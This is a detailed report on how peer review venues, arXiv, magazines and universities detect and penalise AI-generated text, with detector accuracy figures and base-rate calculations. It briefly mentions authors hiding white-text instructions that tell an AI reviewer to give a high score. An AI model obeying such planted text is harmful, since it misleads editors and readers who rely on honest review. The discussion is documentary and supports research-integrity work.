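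The penalty affected people who had done nothing wrong. Any co-authors lost their paper because of one person's reviewing, although ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that this could happen. Area chairs also had to replace deleted reviews, and some reviewers whose papers had been rejected were likely to stop responding. Mao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes one such paper in a batch. Many journals have no comparable penalty, because a reviewer may not have a paper under consideration there and can decline the next invitation.

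Authors can use hidden text too. About a tenth of the posts Chakravorti and colleagues collected discussed tricks such as adding instructions in white text for an AI reviewer to give the paper a high score.

### How arXiv and fiction magazines responded

arXiv depends on volunteer moderators, who check whether a paper is suitable for the site but do not review it. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors* (2025) is the official notice). The Decoder described the reason as a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. The rule reduces the moderators' work by passing the first check to journal and conference reviewers, who have too much work already.

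Submissions to arXiv passed 30,000 in March 2026, more than double the 2020 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain indisputable evidence that they did not check what an AI system had written. This evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a summary. Authors may still use AI, so arXiv has to prove carelessness, which is often visible on the page, but does not have to work out who wrote the text. The Next Web reported that a moderator finds the evidence and a section chair must confirm it.

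Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the growing number of suspect papers put "a major strain" on staff and volunteer moderators. New detection tools take work to test and install, and they quickly become outdated as AI changes and authors adapt. After a suspension, arXiv may require an author's next papers to pass peer review elsewhere, usually until three have passed. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but some suspect papers list people who never agreed to be named.

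Zhao and colleagues estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) that 78.8 percent of invented citations get past arXiv's moderators. Reese Richardson, a research integrity specialist at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of papers a year could qualify for a ban, and that staff would have to decide each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punished only a few, authors would have little reason to check their references.

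Fiction magazines faced the problem earlier. Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words. Willison's *A Concerning Trend* quotes a February 2023 post in which its editor, Neil Clarke, reported that 38 percent of that month's submissions were spam that had led to bans. Clarke noted that magazines with high pay and no deadlines seemed to be hit hardest, because websites about making money from writing recommend them. Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking submissions, as Clarke explained in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023). The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction did the same a few months later, and other publishers followed, according to Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026).

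Clarkesworld has reopened submissions. Clarke (2026) counted 14,805 for the year in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, not including those that led to bans. When the editors suspect AI but aren't sure, they now reject the story without much research and look harder at the author's next one. Monthly submissions rose by roughly 130 in 2025, and monthly suspicious stories rose by about the same number, so suspected AI use accounts for about all of the growth.

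| | Evidence | Who confirms it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, for authors | References that do not exist | Area chair, then program chairs | Rejection, with an appeal |
| ICML, for reviewers | Planted phrases in the review | A person reads each flagged review | Deleted review, and often loss of the reviewer's own paper |
| arXiv | Invented references or leftover chatbot remarks | Moderator, then section chair | One-year suspension |
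| Clarkesworld | Editors' judgment of the story | The editors | Rejection if unsure, ban if confident |

Clarkesworld can act on weak evidence because an author rejected by mistake loses one sale, and a magazine doesn't owe anyone publication. A year's ban from arXiv could damage a scientist's career, so it should require stronger proof.

### Harm from AI use and harm from volume

These cases combine AI misuse with growth in the number of papers. Some of the harm would remain even without that growth. An invented reference misleads readers, a generated review gives authors an opinion that no expert holds, and a reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript to a public chatbot may expose unpublished work. Rules against AI misuse address these harms directly.

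The volume of submissions also causes harm. An author who uses AI within the rules to write three decent papers instead of one triples their demand on editors and reviewers. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a study that found researchers who adopted AI posted 36 percent more preprints than those who did not. They argue that making authors disclose AI use would not reduce the volume, and they think banning AI is unrealistic.

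Some AI misuse increases the number of submissions. Two of the chairs in the interview study had seen authors submit several versions of the same paper, reworded by AI. ICLR's organizers suspected this too. A rule against duplicates applies to these papers whether or not anyone can prove that AI reworded them.

Enforcement against misuse can also increase the workload in the short run. ICML deleted 795 reviews and had to replace some of them, and three people had to look at each ICLR paper with a suspicious reference. Catching careless authors may discourage others from submitting, but none of these organizations has yet shown that doing so reduced the number of papers.

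### Authors writing in a second language

AI clearly helps researchers who don't write easily in English, the language of most leading journals. One chair told Chakravorti and colleagues that many students who spoke English as a second language had become much better at expressing their ideas, and that AI now did the work they used to pay professional copyeditors to do. Another chair used AI to correct and shorten reviews, which makes them easier for authors to read.

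So far, AI help with writing has not led to more acceptances at Organization Science for teams outside the main English-speaking countries. Gartenberg and colleagues compared teams whose members all worked outside those countries with all other teams, though location is an imperfect guide to who is a native speaker. For papers with no sign of AI writing and equally readable abstracts, their model estimates a desk-rejection rate of about 60 percent for teams outside those countries and 28 percent for the others. More AI writing went with more desk rejections, by about the same amount in both groups. Among papers that reached reviewers, heavy AI use went with an 11-point higher rejection rate for the other teams but made almost no difference for teams outside the main English-speaking countries.

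The help may have been useful despite these figures. The authors who used AI most may already have had the weakest English, and an author who gets the same result without paying a copyeditor saves money. Reviewers also judge ideas and methods, which better grammar doesn't change.

Policing can cancel these benefits. The editors who met in April 2026 warned that false positives are a particular risk for people who aren't native speakers. At Organization Science, Pangram gave low scores to nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT, wherever their authors worked, which is reassuring about that detector. But authors who now use AI to polish their English may still be at risk, because a reader going by style may not be able to tell polishing from generation. Some of the stories Clarke finds suspicious may only have been translated by AI, and Clarkesworld rejects those too.

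Even ICLR's search for invented references, which ignores writing style, flagged some honest authors. They had translated the non-English titles of real papers into English, and people had to recognize the software's mistake.

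## Tests of how well people and software detect AI text

Lecturers, moderators and editors usually start to suspect AI misuse because a text reads like AI. Researchers can test how reliable such impressions are by asking people or detectors to sort a mix of human and AI texts and counting the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that a person or program catches.

### People as detectors

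Researchers at the University of Reading slipped exam answers written by ChatGPT in among the scripts that academics were marking blind. The AI answers earned grades at least as high as the students', and the markers almost never flagged them, according to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators*. The 2024 study used an older ChatGPT, but it shows what people notice during ordinary marking. The guide suggests that some markers may have kept quiet about doubts they couldn't verify.

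*Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of the research, describes several early tests in which people did no better than guessing even when they were asked to look for AI text.

Later work found that practice makes a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine native English speakers through Upwork for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* and showed them 60 articles. Half came from American publications such as Scientific American, and half were AI articles on the same topics. The four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57 percent of the AI articles but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, which is close to chance. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

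Five people who often used AI for writing or editing caught 93 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3 or 4 percent of the human ones. They then judged another 240 articles, some of which AI had paraphrased or rewritten to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles in total.

The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The frequent users knew which words AI models overuse and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

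But frontline workers usually judge alone, and individuals did much worse than the group. One of the five caught only 17 percent of the articles by o1-pro, then a new model, and none once the researchers had disguised them. Another wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human-written articles as AI in one round. Having five people read 1,000 essays would also cost $10,000 at the $2 per article that the readers earned.

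In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American master's program in public policy to rate how likely it was that AI had written application essays from 2023 and 2024. Four officers rated all 100 essays and the fifth rated 60. Nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, so the researchers relied on the labels of GPTZero, a commercial detector, which classified half of them as AI-written.

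The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.70, which means that the officers would rate a random AI essay as more likely to be AI-written than a random human essay about 70 percent of the time. Of the essays they judged more likely to be AI-written than human-written, 68 percent were AI-written. Together with the other published figures, this implies that they caught about 72 percent of the AI essays and wrongly suspected about a third of the human ones.

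The program banned AI but did not check for it or investigate anyone. The officers still gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected of being written by AI, even after the researchers controlled for how well each essay was written. Whether AI had actually written the essay made no measurable difference to the rating. An honest applicant whose essay sounded like AI would therefore probably have been marked down too, without being accused or given a chance to respond.

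### Old and new detectors

The first detectors deserved their bad reputation. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, and withdrew it within six months, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*. Turnitin claimed a 1 percent false-positive rate when it launched its detector, then conceded that the rate could be up to four times higher in some cases. Even so, two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly in a 2024 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

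The best commercial detectors have since improved a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages of about 500 words. The passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and all predate 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 10 percent of the fiction. All three caught at least 99 percent of the AI passages generated from a simple prompt.

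A detector that made no mistakes on 495 passages could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6 percent, by a common statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of passages. Each author wrote five of the passages. If the detector tended to misjudge all of an author's work or none of it, the test would amount to only 99 independent checks, and the upper limit would rise to 3 percent.

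In other tests, too, the best tools rarely flagged human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts such as news articles, résumés and reviews. Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages, and GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of longer human texts, as The Decoder reported. The commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words (summarized in Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*), which is a problem for anyone moderating short comments.

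Open-source detectors are far less reliable. In the same comparison, they misjudged up to 78 percent of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open-source methods on human and AI peer reviews. Most struggled to catch AI reviews when set to flag very few human ones. A lecturer who hears that detectors are accurate, or that they are useless, therefore needs to know which detector the claim is about.

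Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, then choose a tool that stays under that limit. They found that only Pangram could meet a strict limit of 0.5 percent without losing accuracy.

Good detectors can still give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a check of 1,000 news articles, half labeled as AI by Pangram and half as human. GPTZero gave a different label for 118 of them, including 108 that it labeled as human and Pangram labeled as AI. Nobody knows which detector was right, and a lecturer with two conflicting scores for one essay would have the same problem.

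### Second-language writers

The most widely cited evidence of bias comes from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English test. According to the summary in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays on average, all seven flagged 18 of them, and at least one flagged 89. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) notes that the same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

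Some detectors look for predictable wording, because AI models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which are also predictable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors' average false-positive rate fell to 11.6 percent.

Newer evidence about bias against second-language writers is much more reassuring. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on thousands of application essays from before ChatGPT and found no sign that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. Turnitin says its detector's false positive rates for first- and second-language writers differ only slightly, and not statistically significantly, on texts of at least 300 words. But Turnitin sells the detector, and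 its evaluation lacked a comparable set of full-length university essays by both groups. HEPI still judges false positives to be worst for students who learned English later, though it mentions a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine assignments.

Researchers also have trouble separating language skill from other influences on style. *Style as a Confound* (2026) argues that higher scores for non-native writers may come from their subject, their discipline's conventions or their personal habits. The study compares original and edited versions of the same texts to hold the author and content constant. Karr and colleagues found differences between disciplines when they ran Pangram on abstracts published from 2023 to 2025. It flagged 27 percent in theology and 2 percent in chemistry. They suspect that detectors react to the long, academic words common in the humanities. But Pangram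 flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in any field, so theologians' greater use of AI in recent years may explain much of the gap.

Evidence about other groups is weaker. The 2026 study of autistic writing used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, so its results can't show how today's tools classify autistic students' writing.

A detector that is fair to unaided writing can still flag second-language writers more often, because more of them use AI. Isley and colleagues found that in the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written for 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones. Second-language writers are therefore more likely to be flagged for AI help that the rules allow.

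### Tools that disguise AI text

Students can try to avoid detection by running AI text through a "humanizer," a program that rewrites it to look human. Tests of one popular humanizer, Undetectable AI, gave very different results. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4 percent of AI-written or AI-edited abstracts after it had rewritten them. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that GPTZero still labeled 87 percent of rewritten AI peer reviews as AI. Pangram labeled 45 percent as AI and another 48 percent as "mixed," meaning partly human and partly AI.

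The two studies used different kinds of text, different versions of Pangram and possibly different humanizer settings. A humanizer may not work for a student, but a lecturer still can't assume that a low score means a human wrote the essay. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense, so some that evaded detection may have been worse than the originals.

Humanizers can also get honest people into trouble. Saha and colleagues ran the humanizer on reviews that people had written and AI had only polished, as a reviewer worried about being flagged might do. GPTZero labeled 66 percent of the humanized reviews as AI, up from 3 percent before.

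Epoch AI gave AI models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors missed between 10 and 18 percent of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. A student could do the same with five old essays and no special software, and the new essay would also fool a lecturer who compares it with the student's earlier work.

### One thousand essays

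A detector's error rates don't tell a lecturer how likely a flag is to be right. That also depends on how many students used AI. Suppose that a department runs 1,000 essays through a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate, and that AI wrote 10 percent of them:

100 AI essays × 80 percent = 80 correct flags

900 human essays × 1 percent = 9 false flags

80 ÷ 89 = 90 percent of flags are correct

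If AI wrote only 2 percent of the essays, the same detector would flag 16 of the 20 AI essays and about 10 of the 980 human ones, so only 62 percent of its flags would be correct. The table also includes a detector with a tenth as many false positives, and human readers with the error rates implied by the test of admissions officers.

| Who judges the 1,000 essays | Share written by AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
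|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 1 percent false positives | 10 percent | 80 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 90 percent |
| Detector, 1 percent false positives | 2 percent | 16 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 62 percent |
| Detector, 0.1 percent false positives | 2 percent | 16 of 20 | 1 of 980 | 94 percent |
| Readers like the admissions officers | 10 percent | 72 of 100 | 300 of 900 | 19 percent |

The last row is the most worrying for frontline workers. Readers who do fairly well in a test where AI wrote half the essays would be wrong about four out of five of the essays they suspected in a course where AI wrote a tenth. The officers probably rated essays as likely AI-written more readily than they would accuse a student, so lecturers who report only their strongest suspicions should be wrong less often.

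Small error rates also add up over a degree. An honest student who submits 40 essays, each with a 1 percent chance of a false flag, has this chance of at least one:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33 percent

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a student who submits about 40 essays has about a 4 percent chance of at least one false flag. This assumes that the errors are independent from essay to essay. If a detector reacts to a student's lasting writing habits, a few students will get many false flags and most will get none.

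Isley and colleagues' data show whether false positives fall repeatedly on the same people, because each applicant submitted at least five essays. In the last admissions cycle before ChatGPT could have had much effect, Pangram labeled 2.8 percent of essays as AI or mixed, presumably all wrongly. If the errors were independent, about 13 percent of applicants with five essays would have had at least one flagged. The actual figure was 11.9 percent, so the errors were only slightly concentrated on particular people. When only the stricter "AI" label is counted, false positives fall to 0.1 percent of essays and 0.5 percent of applicants.

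Repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single flag. In the 40-essay example, fewer than 1 in 100 honest students would get three or more false flags if the errors are independent. A university could use that pattern only if lecturers reported flags to someone who collected them.

### Permitting some AI use but not all of it

These calculations assume that every essay is either written by a person or generated by AI. Many rules permit AI for some purposes, such as correcting grammar, and forbid it for others. Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors could be used to enforce such a rule in peer review, where several conferences let reviewers use AI only to polish their own writing.

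They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, too early to have been written with modern AI. They then had AI models write new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input, polish the human reviews without changing their content, and expand short lists of points taken from those reviews. Including 2,000 reviews they put through a humanizer, the total came to 50,156. The table shows how often two commercial detectors labeled reviews "AI," rather than "mixed" or "human," in the harder part of the test, which used more recent models and more varied prompts.

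| How the reviewer worked | Allowed under a polishing-only rule | Pangram says AI | GPTZero says AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it without AI | Yes | 0 percent | 1 percent |
| Wrote it, then had AI polish it | Yes | 3.1 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Listed the main points, then had AI expand them | No | 92.6 percent | 89.4 percent |
| Had AI write it from a basic prompt | No | 97 percent | 96 percent |

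NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had used AI on all of them, but only for polishing, a 3 percent rate would have meant more than 2,250 false accusations. The rate also depended on which model did the polishing. Pangram flagged 0.5 percent of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5 percent of those polished by a Qwen model. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing.

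A total ban is easier to enforce because a detector only has to find signs that AI touched the text. Under a partial ban, it has to work out how much AI did, and the finished text may not show that. A reviewer's own argument, reworded by AI, can look much like one AI came up with. Suppose that, in 1,000 reviews, AI wrote 20, polished 500 and played no part in 480. At Pangram's rates, it would label about 19 of the AI-written reviews and 16 of the polished ones as AI. Those 16 would be errors under a partial ban that allows polishing, but not under a total ban.

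All 35 accused reviewers would have broken a total ban on AI, but 16 of them would have done nothing wrong under a rule that allowed AI only for polishing. Enforcement of a ban would still miss most violations, because Pangram labeled about three-quarters of polished reviews as human. Most of the reviewers it missed would have used AI only to correct their English, and missing them is a much less serious failure than punishing reviewers who followed the rules.

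A total ban is easier to enforce, but that does not make it the better rule. It forbids harmless help that many second-language writers need, and most of them could ignore it with little risk of being caught. It also works only with a detector that almost never flags unaided writing.

Reviewers can also break a polishing-only rule by accident. Saha and colleagues found that AI models sometimes added new criticisms when asked only to improve a review's language. This happened more often if the reviewer attached the paper, set a generous word limit or did not tell the model to preserve the content. Pangram labeled about a fifth of such reviews as AI.

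The results also cast doubt on Pangram's estimate, in Emi's analysis, that 21 percent of ICLR's reviews were written entirely by AI. Reviews that AI only polished could add very little to that number, since Pangram rarely flags them. But it labels nearly all reviews that AI expanded from a person's notes as AI-written, and nobody knows how many ICLR reviewers used AI that way.

Detectors trained on peer reviews can still mistake human reviews polished with AI for AI-written ones. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports 99.61 percent accuracy for one such detector, even though half of the AI reviews were written with instructions to sound human. But the data contained no polished reviews, which are the hardest to classify. Saha and colleagues trained a detector and tested it on polished reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of them when its training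 included every AI model in the test, but 11.5 percent of those polished by Qwen when its training left that model out. The higher rate matters because conferences can't know in advance which models their reviewers will use.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that most detectors perform poorly on AI text that people have edited, because the human and AI writing become hard to separate. It recommends that institutions agree on how to use detectors instead of leaving each instructor to decide.

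### Testing against a stated rule

In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (September 2026), Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia proposed changing what detectors estimate. They argue that institutions want to know whether someone broke a rule, while detectors estimate whether AI wrote the text. A detector may flag a reviewer who writes a full review and asks AI to correct the English, though this usually breaks no rule. It would miss a reviewer who breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot but writes the review personally.

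Under their proposal, the institution first writes down which uses it permits for each role and task. The test then compares two hypotheses:

H₀: the person produced the work in a way the rule permits

H₁: the person produced the work in a way the rule prohibits

Researchers would calibrate the test by using human drafts or notes to produce many texts, some by permitted methods and some by prohibited ones. The false-positive rate would be the share of permitted texts, including polished ones where polishing is allowed, that the test flags. Before seeing any cases, the institution would choose the highest rate it could accept. Researchers would repeat the procedure for each new AI model, because a fixed collection of old examples soon becomes outdated.

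*Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) applied the AI edits that a course permits to a set of sample essays, then flagged only student essays that fell outside the pattern of those samples. It counted any flagged essay that followed the course's guidelines as a false positive.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also want detectors to report their results differently. Instead of "87 percent AI," a report might give the estimated probability of prohibited drafting as 0.38 and warn that the estimate is unreliable for reviews under 300 words. It could also decline to judge. An accused person could then dispute the assumptions, the sample behind the estimate or its relevance to their case, which is not possible with a bare score. The first consequence would be a request for an explanation, followed by an investigation by people and then a penalty, with stronger evidence needed at each step.

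If permitted and prohibited methods produce the same words, the proposed test will either flag innocent people or catch few guilty ones. The institution will then need other evidence, such as a disclosure, an edit history or a record from an approved AI tool. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia acknowledge that this evidence can be invasive, and that logging a reviewer's keystrokes would create a new problem. Rules are also often too vague to turn into two clear hypotheses. The paper describes a worked design but reports no results from an institution that has used it.

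The proposal would also require someone at the university or conference to write precise rules, run the tests and choose the acceptable error rate. At present, that choice often falls to whichever lecturer looks at the score.

### When the worker has to prove it

A detector score can seem more precise than it is. *Who Wrote This?* points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean a 98 percent chance that AI wrote the essay, a 98 percent chance that the student used AI at some point, or that 98 percent of the text resembles AI writing. These would be different accusations, and a panel that confuses them may find a student guilty of something the software did not measure.

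This confusion is more dangerous because the usual standard of proof is "more likely than not." In the example where AI wrote 2 percent of the essays, a flag is correct 62 percent of the time, so it seems to meet that standard by itself. A university that treated every flag as proof would convict about 10 innocent students for every 16 guilty ones. A panel would also need to know how common AI use was in that course, and it can only guess at that.

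Lecturers' confidence can't replace evidence, since the worst readers in Russell and colleagues' test were almost as confident as the best. Experienced readers can point to the words and sentences that made them suspicious and explain why, which gives the student something to challenge. But Bassett and colleagues object that human writers use the same words and patterns.

A lecturer can make flags more reliable by combining human judgment with a detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are written by AI, and readers like the admissions officers suspect 372 essays, including 72 of the AI ones. If the lecturer runs only those 372 through the detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 1 percent false positives, it would flag about 57 AI essays and 3 human ones, so 95 percent of the flags would be correct. However, it would miss 43 of the 100 AI essays. The calculation assumes that readers and software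 make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both react to formal, predictable prose.

Khaleel and colleagues reported that each case took an average of 162 minutes of staff time. At that rate, pursuing all 372 suspicions would take about 1,000 hours, and pursuing only the 60 that the detector confirmed would take 162 hours. Staff would have to use those hours to find out how each student had written the essay, because the files of the three innocent students would hold the same evidence as the other 57: a reader's suspicion and a high detector score.

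## Ways of reallocating the work and how they have fared

Finding out how someone wrote an essay or a manuscript takes time, whoever does it. Some institutions have handed the job to specialists or made students and authors supply evidence of how they wrote their work. Others have changed the work they set so that less of it needs checking. Software and AI companies could take over part of the job, and an institution can also drop its rule on AI use. Most of these reforms are recent, so there is more evidence about why institutions chose them than about how well they work.

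### Specialist staff

If each job goes to whoever can do it with the least effort, lecturers should notice possible misuse and specialists should decide the cases. *The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report by the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which reviews standards at UK universities, describes a university that has moved in this direction, responding to a rise in AI cases by creating an integrity oversight committee and an integrity office in each school. The agency drew on its own reviews and on online discussions with staff and student volunteers.

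A university that does this has to train its specialists and make clear who decides. York had not always trained the panel members Nowak interviewed, and Adelphi did not make clear who decided.

Specialists see many cases, so they can notice a student's third suspicious essay or a department that mostly reports international students. Reporting patterns matter because the students whom staff report may not be the ones who break the rules, as Eaton and Moya point out in *Horizon Scanning Report on Academic and Institutional Integrity*. But a specialist who misunderstands detector scores will repeat the mistake in every case, harming accused students.

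Central handling does not guarantee fairness either. *UK universities' academic misconduct procedures are not fair* (Fairbairn and Sokol, 2026) reports a survey of experienced lawyers, who consistently doubted that the procedures were consistent and robust. Lawyers mostly see cases that have gone badly, but many of these procedures already use panels and officers.

The cost of specialists appears in the university's budget, but nobody records the evenings and research time that lecturers spend checking students' work. An integrity office can therefore look like a new expense even when it saves time overall.

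A university could instead pay the people who already do the checking. In the SOAS example, an assistant marked 300 scripts and spent half an hour on each of 30 doubtful ones. A slightly longer allowance for every script would have covered that work:

30 doubtful scripts × 30 minutes = 900 minutes

900 minutes ÷ 300 scripts = 3 minutes per script

A flat allowance does not reward markers for suspecting more students. It does not reduce the work either, but it moves the cost from the assistant to the university that made the rule.

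### Changing the task

Lecturers have much less to investigate when someone watches students do the work. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, concludes in *Making AI work for students* (2026) that assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective. It found that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard, and that universities usually can't establish for certain whether a student followed the rules. The regulator and its research partner, Advance HE, spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions, but did not compare results before and after a reform.

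The University of Sydney divides its assessments into two kinds. In secure assessments, such as supervised exams, staff control whether students use AI. In open assessments, such as essays written at home, students may use it. Lecturers don't have to work out who wrote an open essay, because the university relies on the secure assessments to show what students can do by themselves.

British universities have shown interest in similar "two-lane" models, but QAA's reviews found that these were more often stated intentions than established practice. Assessment is changing in other ways. In a survey cited in *The Perfect Storm*, 65 percent of UK students said in 2026 that their assessments had changed in response to AI, up from 32 percent in 2024. Dickinson and Marshall report in *Trained to stop learning* that the design of an assessment, rather than the university's AI policy, determines whether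 students use AI to learn or just to produce work.

Students can misuse AI in an unsupervised exam at home, just as they can in an essay. About three in four UK universities use remote online exams that count toward final grades, and 70 percent plan to continue, according to The Spectator Australia's summary of a report for the think tank Policy Exchange by Newton, who ran the list experiment on cheating. Only 10 percent use online supervision for all of these exams.

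Staff told QAA that they were short of rooms for large exams and of time for vivas. Marking a portfolio of drafts takes longer than marking one essay, and staff at one institution feared having to read 70 pages of evidence per student. Suppose a course has 150 students and gives each a 15-minute viva:

150 × 15 minutes = 37.5 hours with one examiner, or 75 hours with two

Investigating six suspicious essays at the average of 162 minutes each would take about 16 hours. A viva for every student therefore takes at least twice as long as pursuing the suspicions, although it also tests the students whom nobody suspected. Replacing the essay with the viva could make up for the extra time, because marking 150 essays at 20 minutes each takes 50 hours, but a course that kept both would not save those hours.

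These formats also have educational drawbacks. Igor Chirikov, who led the *Science* study of AI cheating, warned in Kapoor's interview that controlled exams cover only a narrow set of skills that students can show in a limited time. Research universities also teach skills that need long engagement, such as drafting and redrafting an argument or working through difficult code. Chirikov and colleagues recommend finding new ways to measure students' abilities that can't be faked with AI, but admit this is hard.

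Sydney's division keeps the long essay, but the essay becomes weaker evidence of what the student can do alone. The regulator worries about grades that prove nothing, while Chirikov worries about skills that nobody tests. A university with plenty of staff could avoid both problems by discussing each long essay with the student who wrote it.

Exams prevent most false accusations of AI misuse, but students who do badly under time pressure may get grades that understate what they know. Vivas can disadvantage some disabled students. In *Keeping the learning real in the AI age requires coordination*, Abrahams and McVitty (2026) conclude from discussions with university leaders and student representatives that supervised assessments are hard to run at scale and raise inclusion problems. Abrahams works for Studiosity, which sells study support to universities and ran the project with Wonkhe.

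### Making the student or author supply the evidence

Declarations are the easiest way to shift some of the work. A student signs a form saying how they used AI, often next to a statement of what the assignment allows. QAA calls such forms near-routine at UK institutions that have engaged with AI.

HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) examined 96 policies by counting keywords. It classed 83 as mainly about education and only four as mainly about detection, though "misconduct" appeared more often than "guidance." These counts measure vocabulary, so a policy classed as educational can still make students responsible for proving they followed the rules. When it published the study, HEPI (2026) noted that no policy explicitly said students were trusted to use AI responsibly, and that many required declarations, retained evidence and verification.

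A declaration reminds honest students of the rule, which may prevent some misuse. It does little to identify students who lie, because the university still has to prove that AI wrote the work. It can also make honest students look suspicious. Students told QAA that they hesitated to declare even permitted use because they feared how staff would react.

Wonkhe found that UK misconduct procedures increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with few safeguards. In all three, the university builds its case from what the student says. This suits a university with no source to point to, but it makes the case depend more on the student's memory, confidence and willingness to admit things under pressure.

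A hypothetical case in Wonkhe's *Now that's what I call The Secret Life of Students 2026* shows how this could go wrong. Amara is an international postgraduate with dyslexia whose publicly funded software suggests rewordings. A detector gives her dissertation a score of 67 percent, and the university calls her to a viva four months after she submitted it. Nobody shows her the detection report, and she struggles to remember how she used her sources.

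The ombudsman already advises universities to share the evidence and allow for the time that has passed. Following this advice takes staff time, because universities have to prepare the file earlier and hold the viva sooner. Skipping these steps saves staff time but puts more of the risk of error on students like Amara.

Process records show how a text was written, which gives students better evidence than their memory. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that produces these records. The instructor chooses whether students may use AI freely, only to polish text, only through a chat window or not at all. As a student writes, the platform logs typing, pasting, use of the built-in AI and each time the student leaves the window. It then issues a certificate with a replay of the session and a digital signature that reveals later tampering. Turnitin and Grammarly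 sell products with some of the same features.

The researchers assigned separate groups of 30 paid online workers to act as task-setters, writers and readers of certificates. Readers rated the fairness and trustworthiness of the evidence at 4.36 out of 5 on average. Writers rated their side of the system 3.73, partly because some were uneasy about the recording. None of them faced an accusation, so the scores are weak evidence of how students would feel if a university used the records against them.

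Zhu and colleagues also had an AI agent operate the platform, typing as if it were the student. Their detector caught 17 of 20 agent sessions and flagged none of the 17 human ones. With so few human sessions, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about one in six. The researchers warn that a certificate can't rule out outside help, because a student can read AI text on a phone and type it in by hand.

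When institutions record how students write, students have to use the approved software and markers have to read the logs. Some students told QAA that assessing the writing process felt like a check on whether they had cheated. Zhu and colleagues recommend clear limits on who can see the recordings and how long an institution keeps them.

Caps, fees and identity checks target people who submit in bulk to journals, forums and software projects. A cap would have done little to stop the pull requests that maintainers labeled as slop, because few of those authors were submitting in bulk. Identity checks make it harder for a banned author to return under another name, and they could help arXiv confirm that everyone listed on a paper agreed to be named. But many Reddit members would not post under their real names, and those who discuss addiction or illness have good reason not to.

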